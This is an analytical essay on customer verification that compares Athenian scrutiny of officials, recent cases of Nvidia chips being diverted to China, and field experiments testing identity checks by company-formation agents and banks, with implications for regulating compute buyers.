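Theramenes is the only candidate known to have failed his scrutiny before the Amnesty. The Athenians elected him general, probably for 405/4 BC, and then rejected him. In Lysias's *Against Agoratus*, the speaker says they judged him "disloyal to your democracy". But the speaker said this in about 399, after Theramenes had become one of the Thirty, and may have been interpreting the decision in light of later events. Todd lists other explanations scholars have suggested, including Theramenes's part in the trial that led to the execution of several generals in 406, and his links with the exiled general Alcibiades.

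Whatever the reason, rejection did not end Theramenes' career. The next year the Athenians sent him to negotiate with Sparta with full powers, and he used the position to help bring down the democracy. Even if the examiners had rejected him because they saw that he was dangerous, the scrutiny kept him out of only one office and did not stop him from getting a more important job.

Aristogeiton owed money to the state, and his enemies accused him of other wrongs too. Dinarchus says the court rejected him after witnesses testified that he had left his exiled father without basic necessities and had stolen from fellow prisoners in jail. Neglecting his father, like owing the state money, was a legal ground for excluding him. His accusers probably brought up the thefts to make the jurors dislike him.

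Demosthenes was chosen by lot for the Council in the early 340s. In *Against Meidias*, he complains that his enemy Meidias, who had already tried to implicate him in a murder, "denounced me at the scrutiny" and put him in real danger. Todd takes this as a threat that Meidias never carried out. Demosthenes did serve, since he mentions conducting sacrifices on the Council's behalf. He points out that Meidias did not object to the sacrifices, which would have been odd if Meidias had really believed he was a murderer. The quarrel was personal, but a homicide charge would have been a proper ground for rejection if Meidias could have proved it.

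### Abuse, exception or new law

If Headlam was right that political accusations were an abuse, an Athenian who could not prosecute a supporter of the Thirty waited until he was chosen by lot for an office and then attacked him at his scrutiny. The rejection of Theramenes does not refute this, even if it was political, because it came after 411, the year of the first of the two coups that Headlam blamed. Some scholars have looked for earlier cases. In Aristophanes's *Knights*, a comedy of 424, a character threatens to say that his opponent's grandfather was one of a tyrant's bodyguards, but Todd finds nothing to connect the threat with a scrutiny.

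Other historians have argued that the Amnesty allowed such attacks. Dorjahn reasoned in 1946 that they must have been a recognised exception because they happened, but by that reasoning any common breach of a rule would count as an exception. A better argument is that the Amnesty protected men from punishment for the past but did not promise them a share of power, and a rejected candidate apparently lost only the office. But the accusers blurred this distinction by making rejection sound like a punishment. In Lysias, Philon's accuser says that Philon deserves slavery and that the Council should inflict at least the "dishonor" of rejection on him.

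Hashiba thought the candidates' silence about the Amnesty showed that it did not apply. Todd replies that a defendant who relied on it might have seemed unsure of his case on the facts. Not all the candidates were silent, however. The man who stayed in the town appealed to the oaths, and Evandros's accuser expected Evandros to do the same. The accuser argued that the people distinguished between men who had merely remained in the town, whom they honoured, and those who had committed crimes there. The historian Bearzot sees this as an attempt to reinterpret the Amnesty so that it protected only people who had done little wrong.

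A third group of historians thinks the Athenians changed the law. Their main evidence is one sentence in the case against Evandros (Lysias 26.9), where the accuser says the scrutiny law's author "had chiefly in view the magistrates of the oligarchy". Mogens Herman Hansen made the fullest case that this refers to a statute passed after 403. Adeleye agreed but dated the statute slightly differently, and Feyel has since taken the same view as Hansen. If they are right, the accusers were applying the law, and anyone who had held office under the Thirty could expect to fail.

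Todd does not believe this law existed. Athenian speakers often attributed their own opinions to a lawgiver, and he thinks the accuser was doing so here. A new statute would not have solved the problem with the Amnesty either, because the whole city, rather than one accuser, would then have been remembering wrongs.

The rest of the speech supports Todd. Later, the accuser says that the worst offenders caused the people to "decree the institution of scrutinies". That cannot be literally true, because the Athenians had been holding scrutinies since about 430 at the latest. Hansen could reply that the accuser was referring loosely to an amendment, but if the accuser spoke that loosely, his wording elsewhere is a weak basis for reconstructing a statute.

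The accuser's strategy is also hard to explain if there was a firm ban, since he would have needed only to prove that Evandros had held a post under the Thirty and have the clerk read the law. Instead, he argues about Evandros's character, the powers of an archon and how the Council would look if it approved him. The clerk may have read the law in the lost opening. Mantitheos's remark about former cavalrymen on the Council is less of a problem for Hansen, since a law could have excluded those who held office under the Thirty but not those who rode in their cavalry. Still, a single sentence from a hostile speaker is too little evidence for a law that no other source mentions.

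Todd himself compares the scrutiny to the US Senate's hearings on Supreme Court nominees. Between 1793 and 1894, 21 nominations failed, eight of them by a vote to reject. From then until 1968 the Senate rejected only one nominee, and two other nominations were withdrawn. It rejected one nominee in 1969, one in 1970 and one in 1987, and hearings since then have concentrated on nominees' judicial ideology. Americans still disagree about whether the Constitution's words "advice and consent" allow this. The clause did not change in that time, so a check can become political without a new law. One successful attack may be enough to encourage others. This seems the most plausible account of Athens in the years after the war, when many people had grievances and could raise them at the scrutiny.

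### Counting scrutinies and rejections

Aristotle puts the number of officials at home in the fifth century at about 700, and Hansen (1980), in *Seven Hundred Archai in Classical Athens*, examines that figure. With the 500 councillors, that makes 1,200 scrutinies a year. From the restoration of the democracy in 403 BC to its suppression in 322 is 81 years:

(500 + 700) × 81 = 97,200

The total is approximate because the number of officials must have varied, and it counts each archon once although each had two hearings. Even with half as many officials outside the Council, the total would still be close to 70,000.

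Against this, the cases above include just two rejections in those 81 years, those of Leodamas and Aristogeiton. (Theramenes failed before 403.) That is one in 48,600, but it would be a mistake to treat this as a rejection rate. The number of recorded rejections depends on two unknowns:

recorded rejections = scrutinies × share rejected × share of rejections that left a trace

If the examiners rejected 2 per cent of candidates, there would have been 1,944 rejections, and we would know of about one in a thousand. If they rejected 0.02 per cent, there would have been about 19, and we would know of about one in ten. The two known cases are consistent with either rate, although the first would mean a check a hundred times stricter.

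Probably only a small share of the hearings left a trace. Nobody paid a speechwriter for an uncontested hearing, and poorer candidates could not have afforded one for a contested hearing. Later copyists preserved only some of the speeches. Leodamas's rejection is known only because his successor's case also became a dispute, and Aristogeiton's because his enemies brought it up when they prosecuted him for other things. An obscure man whom a court rejected as a market inspector was very unlikely to have prominent enemies whose speeches would record it.

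Citizens generally put themselves forward for the lot, so anyone who expected trouble at the scrutiny could choose not to enter. A count of rejections would miss any men deterred in this way. The Athenians drew reserves for the Council, which suggests that they expected some candidates to fail, but reserves were also useful when a councillor died.

It is also unclear when political challenges stopped. Feyel thinks the scrutiny lost its political role from about 380, as the civil-war generation died out, and became a test of morals. Todd objects that Feyel's examples of moral tests, the cases of Philon and Mantitheos, are both earlier than that. Lysias also seems to have stopped writing around 380, so his speeches would end then even if the challenges continued. Still, the concentration of scrutiny speeches in his work is probably not just due to chance in which texts were copied. Todd finds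 no sign that anyone selected these speeches for their subject, and the only scrutiny speech attributed to another orator is a lost one by Dinarchus. Political challenges were probably more common in Lysias's time, but we don't know by how much.

### Rivals as accusers

The accusers did know things that officials might have missed. Philon's accuser found witnesses who could testify about Oropus, the donated money and the burial. A magistrate asking the standard questions would probably not have heard about Oropus or the money. Since anyone could accuse a candidate, the city got this information without employing investigators.

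Accusers were also free to choose which candidates to challenge. Meidias pursued an enemy. Thrasybulus opposed one candidate for an archonship and supported the next, even though the second man's record was, according to his accuser, at least as bad. A harmless man with determined enemies could therefore face a harder scrutiny than a dangerous man with friends. Because the grounds for objection were not limited, an accuser who could not show that a candidate had broken a law could argue, as Philon's did, that the candidate should have behaved better than the law required.

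A compute regulator that let anyone object to a customer on any ground would have a similar problem, since the people with the most to say would often be the customer's competitors. A rival developer might well know that a start-up's real managers work in Shenzhen, which the regulator should want to hear. The regulator would have less reason to hear that the founder once supported an unpopular politician. It could accept information from rivals but limit objections to published criteria. It could also give more weight to records whose keepers would lose money by falsifying them, as Mantitheos asked the Council to do. A cloud company's bills are a fair modern example, because a provider that left chip-hours off a customer's bill would lose the revenue from them.

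A candidate rejected at the Athenian scrutiny apparently faced no further penalty, which limited the harm a malicious accuser could do. He kept his property and, as far as anyone can tell, his citizen rights, unless he had already lost them for some other reason. An AI developer could lose much more from a refusal alone, because waiting several more months for chips might let a competitor release its model first. Competitors would therefore have more to gain from a false accusation than most Athenians did, and the regulator would need a way to penalise false accusers.

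## What chip diversion cases show about checks on compute buyers

The surviving Athenian speeches come from hearings where someone objected to a candidate. Most of the public evidence on restricted chip sales is about buyers that sellers approved and that officials or reporters later suspected.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them out. It split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation. By November 2025 it had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion or more (Grunewald 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

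One concern about Megaspeed is that it rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald explains that this was generally legal, provided that neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The sellers therefore had to find out where Megaspeed and its parent were based, which on paper was Singapore. But reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were in China. Alibaba had also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as collateral. A lender can have considerable power over a borrower without owning any shares, so a test based on headquarters or share ownership could easily miss that power.

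Megaspeed bought most of its first $2 billion of chips through the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States had sanctioned for aiding the Chinese military. As the seller, that subsidiary was partly responsible for judging whether Megaspeed was too close to China.

The more serious allegation is that some of the chips went to China. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many were in the warehouses. Chips stored in a warehouse have not been smuggled, but it is odd for a rental company to store so many.

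Megaspeed denies smuggling. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in person. The US Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They found insufficient evidence of offences by her, but warned her for knowingly understating her role. They are still investigating the company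 and six other people.

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The listing therefore concerns Megaspeed's eligibility to buy chips in future and does not establish what happened to the chips it already had. One of the other listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

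### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China without the required licences. Fortune (2026) reports that Super Micro is not a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that the declared buyer, a Southeast Asian firm the indictment calls "Company-1", was a front, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and Converge Digest reports that about $510 million of them allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Super Micro's compliance staff had to judge whether Company-1 was the real customer. Prosecutors say the defendants deceived those staff and US officials with false records and staged inspections.

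In October one defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea does not establish that Liaw is guilty or that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is now due in March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

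| | Megaspeed's rentals | Megaspeed's missing chips | Super Micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared customer | Megaspeed | Megaspeed | "Company-1" in Southeast Asia |
| Alleged real user | Alibaba and other Chinese companies | Unnamed users in China | Customers in China |
| Check then required | Headquarters of the chips' owner and its parent | The same, and a licence for any chips going to China | A licence for any servers going to China |
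| Who checked | The chip sellers | The sellers, then Nvidia's auditors and officials from two countries | Super Micro's compliance staff and US officials |
| Status, December 2026 | Generally legal at the time | Under investigation; Megaspeed denies smuggling | One guilty plea, one trial pending, one fugitive |

Better identity checks might have made little difference to the rentals, because these were generally legal. In the Super Micro case the rule was clear enough, but people at the seller allegedly lied about who the customer was. BIS's November rule addresses the rentals by changing who is eligible, though it would do much less to stop an employee who is willing to deceive his own compliance department.

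Both cases had warning signs that a seller could have looked for before shipping anything. Grunewald, who identifies the buyer in the Super Micro case from press reports as a Bangkok firm called OBON, notes that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. According to Thairath Online's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Megaspeed's imports were worth thousands of times the cash it held, and it did not explain where the money came from. Checking whether a customer has enough electricity and money for its order is cruder than tracing its owners, but harder to defeat with forged documents.

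### How many chips reached China

The most carefully documented estimate, from the research institute Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

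Epoch made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. In simplified form:

chips smuggled = chips alleged × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

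If half of the 282,000 allegedly smuggled chips reached China and investigators detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 564,000 (282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25). It would be 1.4 million with a detection rate of 10 per cent, and about 176,000 with a rate of 80 per cent. Epoch ran this kind of calculation many times with randomly drawn values and got a median of about 530,000.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch's central estimate of about 25 per cent draws partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is reasonable without better data, but chip smugglers may be easier or harder to catch than tax evaders.

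For its second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips in China by the number each sold. It assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypassed the dealers. This gave about 700,000 chips. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

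Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents allegedly diverted, or 89 per cent. Nvidia says it has found nearly all of Megaspeed's chips since Epoch published this estimate in April 2026. If that is right, the total falls to about 171,000. Epoch's model partly allows for this, since its range for the number of chips Megaspeed diverted goes down to zero. Few of the allegations have been through a court. The case of Hao Global, a Texas company, is smaller but has a firmer basis, as its plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China.

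Earlier estimates were somewhat lower. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These figures do not independently confirm Epoch's, because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the think tank's number and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

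In November 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. The estimate, given without a range, comes from a model built by SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, to track where AI chips are made and where they go. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which implies one kilowatt per chip. At two kilowatts each, a plausible figure for newer chips with their cooling and networking, the total would be 750,000. SemiAnalysis was also writing almost a year after Epoch's cut-off date, so both firms' estimates could be right.

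*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) compares trade statistics and finds that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports shipping to China. The paper explains that China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The statistics also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, and the paper argues that only AI servers are that expensive.

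This is good evidence that many AI servers reached China indirectly, but some of the shipments may have been legal, because the United States has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China since December 2025. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had arrived under those licences by November 2026, which would be worth $2 billion at eight chips to a server and $400,000 a server. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026, so licensed sales could explain only part of it.

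None of these estimates gives the failure rate of the checks, because they count only chips that got through. Epoch excluded attempts known to have failed, and sellers seldom announce that they turned away a suspicious customer. If ten barred buyers obtained chips last year, sellers may have refused another 90, which would mean the checks stopped 90% of barred buyers, or they may have refused none. Indictments and press reports would look the same in both cases.

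### The seller's conflict of interest

A company that checks its own customers loses revenue immediately when it rejects one, while the penalty for selling to the wrong buyer may come years later or never.

Suppose a seller stands to make $50 million on an order and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the buyer is a front. If the authorities catch one front in four, the chance of a penalty is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. Refusing the order would then make financial sense only if the penalty exceeded $1 billion. This ignores reputational damage and the possibility that executives go to prison, both of which make refusal more attractive. The seller also has little reason to investigate further, because doing so would either add expense to the same sale or lose the customer.

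The conflict can also exist inside a company, between its sales staff and its compliance staff. CFO Dive reports that Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it maintains "a robust compliance program". Both statements could be true, and $2.5 billion of servers could still have gone to a front company if, as prosecutors allege, a senior executive was helping it.

Audits after the sale have a similar problem. Nvidia looked for the missing chips at one of its own large customers, and the law firm now counting them works for Megaspeed. Nvidia also asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their Southeast Asian customers, though both companies had profited from the sales under review, according to Fortune (2025). An interested party can still count honestly, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the count if a government or an unconnected auditor could repeat it. Singapore's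 fraud investigation into server sales began with an anonymous tip, according to the same Fortune report.

Nvidia says it complies with export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. In 2025 it told the Financial Times that smuggled data centres are a poor investment because it services only authorised products, according to aggregoctt's *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a repost of the newspaper's report. The report found no evidence that Nvidia knew of or took part in the diversion.

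Much of this reply is fair, since a chipmaker is often several sales away from the final user. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS blacklisted it, though only after Commerce had asked for its records. The reply is much less convincing when a direct customer's orders far exceed its cash or its access to electricity, because the seller can discover that before shipping the chips.

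### The first weeks of the November rule

The rule is already affecting business, though most of the evidence comes from SemiAnalysis and unconfirmed press reports. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. Nanos and colleagues cite a South Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries that now need licences. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

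These reports suggest that the rule has changed how sellers choose their customers. When a company could lose access to a whole market over one bad sale, refusing everyone in a risky country may be cheaper than finding out which customers are honest. A Malaysian hospital group waiting for its servers would suffer as much as a front company. The $12.58 billion therefore measures how much commerce the rule has disrupted, but is a poor guide to how much of it would have benefited barred users.

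Chinese developers may also adapt. SemiAnalysis expects them to train more of their models at home and run the finished ones in overseas data centres. Nanos and colleagues add that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Singapore has cooperated without adopting the American rules. The day after the blacklisting, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was investigating whether Megaspeed had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore's focus on its own law limits how much help BIS can expect, because that law may treat lying to a supplier as fraud but does not prohibit renting chips to Alibaba.

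BIS has modest resources for all this. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of controlled product. The servers in the Super Micro indictment were worth 13 times as much. BIS's exporter services office answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries that year, 4,755 more than the year before, according to the agency's *FY 2025 Annual Report*. The November rule will presumably bring many more inquiries from data centres that have never had to deal with export law.

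Trade policy, as well as money, may limit enforcement. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS added no companies to the Entity List in the first half of 2026. In a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, former Commerce official Kevin Kurland blamed trade policy for an earlier part of this pause. An unnamed source in the same report said that dozens of Chinese companies identified in 2025 as security risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to universities had not been listed. If that is right, officials had already checked these companies and the government chose not to act, so a larger enforcement budget would not have changed the outcome.

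BIS also has not explained how it will judge whether the new rule works. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for singling out the five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion. A fall in shipments to those countries would be easy to measure, but it could also happen because smugglers had started using another country.

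## Field experiments on identity checks in banking and company formation

In finance, researchers have posed as customers and recorded what firms asked them for. These experiments come much closer to measuring how often checks fail than the smuggling estimates and court cases on compute buyers, which don't show a failure rate.

Their results bear on a common argument for checking compute customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for halting dangerous training runs and calls KYC for compute "a natural extension of its success in finance". As an example of serious enforcement, it cites the $1.3 billion that the US Treasury fined TD Bank in 2024 for KYC failures. The fine shows that a regulator was willing to punish a bank, but it is an odd example of success, because a large, supervised bank had neglected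 its checks for years. According to the US Justice Department, three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts between 2019 and 2023.

### Shopping for untraceable companies

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and own property. Most have lawful uses. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wants authorities to be able to find out who owns shell companies. This depends largely on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for a fee.

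Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games* (2012), tested whether firms that set up companies identified their customers. They sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, under the names of 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company for tax, liability and confidentiality reasons, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm required. The firms didn't know they were part of a study.

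The researchers randomly assigned versions of the email. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. A second consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities, a combination that international guidance treats as a sign of possible terrorist financing. Other versions kept the consultant from the basic version but mentioned the FATF's identification rule, mentioned penalties as well, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

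Of the firms that replied, 22 per cent asked for no identification. About 26 per cent asked for something weaker than the international standard, which the researchers took to be a certified copy of a government photo document. The rest were split about equally between firms that met the standard and firms that turned the customer down.

The table gives results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms. The last column is a calculation from the researchers' counts.

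| Version of the email | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Asked for certified ID, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless consultant | 44.9% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 48.6% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 33% |
| Penalties mentioned | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 32% |
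| Extra payment offered | 49.9% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

Findley and colleagues were particularly worried that firms asked the apparently corrupt customer for certified documents less often. The last column suggests a milder reading. Fewer firms answered him, but those that did treated him much as they would have treated a Norwegian. This comparison is weaker than the randomised one, because the firms that answered him may have been unusual. Still, neither reading fits the "risk-based approach" in the FATF's rules, under which riskier customers should face closer checks.

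The effect of offering extra money is also hard to interpret. The offer reduced demands for certified documents, and the researchers concluded that many firms would break the rules for a bribe. But fewer firms offered to form a company without asking for any identification, although that difference could be due to chance.

Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. Mentioning penalties from the FATF had no clear effect either. In a separate American sample, naming the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, reduced the share of emails that drew an offer without identification from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. American firms had good reason to fear the IRS, whereas the FATF cannot fine company agents.

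About half the international emails and 77 per cent of the American ones went unanswered. If firms were deliberately ignoring suspicious customers, the checks worked better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers sent the silent firms a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90 per cent ignored that as well.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't buy any companies. Some firms that asked for no identification in their first emails might have required a passport before filing the papers.

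### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

The researchers also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, 7.8 firms in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens to get one offer of a company without showing any identification. No firm they approached in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas, among other places, made such an offer.

American firms did especially badly. Of those that replied, 41.5 per cent asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only ten of 1,722 firms met the full standard. Sharman's Good Authority article *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes how a journalist from the American broadcaster NPR bought two companies in 2012, one through a firm in Belize that checked the journalist's identity and one through a firm in Delaware that didn't.

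The researchers concluded that enforcing the rule can't be very expensive, since poor countries did it better than rich ones. They also noted that several countries that regulated company agents had nearly perfect records, whereas the United States didn't license agents at all. The study's best evidence that KYC can succeed comes from the regulated countries, where agents had a legal duty to identify customers and somebody inspected their files. This doesn't prove that regulation was the cause, because havens were also under heavy foreign pressure to improve their reputations.

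A criminal needs only one careless firm. Across the international sample, 8.4 per cent of emails produced an offer without identification. If each answer were independent, a customer who wrote to 20 firms would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one such offer:

1 − (1 − 0.084)^20 ≈ 0.83

### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails, after many governments had tightened their rules on company ownership. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of emails. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent, and refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent.

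They treat the comparison cautiously because some firms had closed, others had opened, and the second search for firms was more thorough. The results are weak evidence that checks got worse, but they make it hard to argue that a decade of reform had made the checks much better.

One of the main reforms in that decade was the public register of company owners. British law required owners to declare themselves but did not require them to prove who they were, and one entry was for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". (Britain has since begun to verify identities.)

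The same paper compares the first experiment with a database of financial regulations in 61 jurisdictions. Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have more careful company agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation. The United States was the most important exception, as its agents were much less careful than its laws would suggest. A regulator that judged compute rules by how many countries had adopted them could similarly overestimate how well they were followed.

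### Applying to the world's banks

Banks might check identities better than company agents do, since regulators supervise them closely and sometimes fine them billions of dollars. To test this, Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up real companies and tried to open bank accounts for them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), an early version of the study, describes 15,563 approaches to about 5,000 banks, drawn from the membership list of SWIFT, the network that carries instructions for international payments. Each bank received three emails, at least three months apart.

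This time the researchers told no lies, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. One of them, who really did work as a consultant, owned the companies. They varied the risk by registering companies in different places. Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk baseline, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles suggested tax evasion, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh suggested corruption, and Pakistan suggested terrorist financing. In some emails the researchers also mentioned international standards, penalties or the local central bank's rules, and in some they insisted on secrecy. They also chose at random whether to state the company's business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

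Banks answered 22.7 per cent of the emails. They were more likely to ignore or refuse customers who insisted on secrecy and the Pakistani entities. Most other differences were small, and the standards and penalties again had little effect. Banks willing to deal with a risky customer didn't check it more carefully, and tended to ask the same questions of every customer they accepted.

The amount of business made no significant difference either. If banks ignored the rules out of greed, a customer with $30 million should have tempted them more than one with $500,000. Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them, and the scholars expected banks to respond much more strongly to risk than they did. The researchers' explanation is that large organisations follow scripts. An employee with a checklist can ask everybody for a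 passport, but it is difficult to write a checklist for deciding which customers are suspicious.

The published article is slightly more favorable to the banks. The abstract accompanying Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes them as "moderately responsive to risk", though it adds that the effects were small. In *Banking bad?*, a summary for the journal that published the article, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) write more bluntly that "these rules don't work". The abstract's wording seems closer to the evidence, because the experiment tested how banks answer an unsolicited email from abroad, and some might have checked a customer more closely before opening the account.

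Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Britain's financial regulator that suggests the later stages had problems too. The regulator found that more than half of the banks it examined had failed to carry out the extra checks required for high-risk customers, and some excused this by saying that the customer was "very nice".

An identity check is of little use if the passport belongs to the wrong person. About a third of the banks' requests for identity documents didn't specify that they had to be the owner's, so the representative who wrote the email could apparently have sent his own. Professional stand-ins, or nominees, often serve as directors of hundreds of companies without knowing what those companies do. In 2009 Thai officials found North Korean weapons on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company whose director was Lu Zhang. Findley, Nielson and Sharman's 2014 book *Global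 Shell Games* recounts that a court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, but soon released her because she knew nothing of any other crimes. A bank could have verified her identity without learning about the weapons.

### Money intercepted and money spent

Field experiments show whether firms ask the right questions but not whether asking them reduces crime, and the evidence on that is much weaker.

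The best-known estimate of the costs and results of anti-money-laundering rules is by the researcher Ronald Pol. According to a passage quoted in *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 per cent, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. Pol warns in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. But even if he had overstated the costs threefold and understated the recoveries threefold, businesses would still be spending about $11 for every dollar recovered.

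Other estimates of the share intercepted are higher but still low. Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put it below 1 per cent, according to The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper. A report described in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* gives 2.2 to 4.4 per cent for the European Union. That range is the sums seized as a share of estimated revenues of €92 billion to €188 billion in nine criminal markets, and it excludes other crime.

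Defenders of the checks can object that an interception rate leaves out deterrence. Suppose criminals would make $4 trillion a year without checks, and the checks deter a quarter of that. If the authorities seize $3 billion of the remaining $3 trillion, the interception rate is 0.1 per cent, even though the checks have prevented $1 trillion of crime. The rate could be the same if they had prevented none. It is therefore a poor measure of success, but that isn't evidence that the checks deter anybody.

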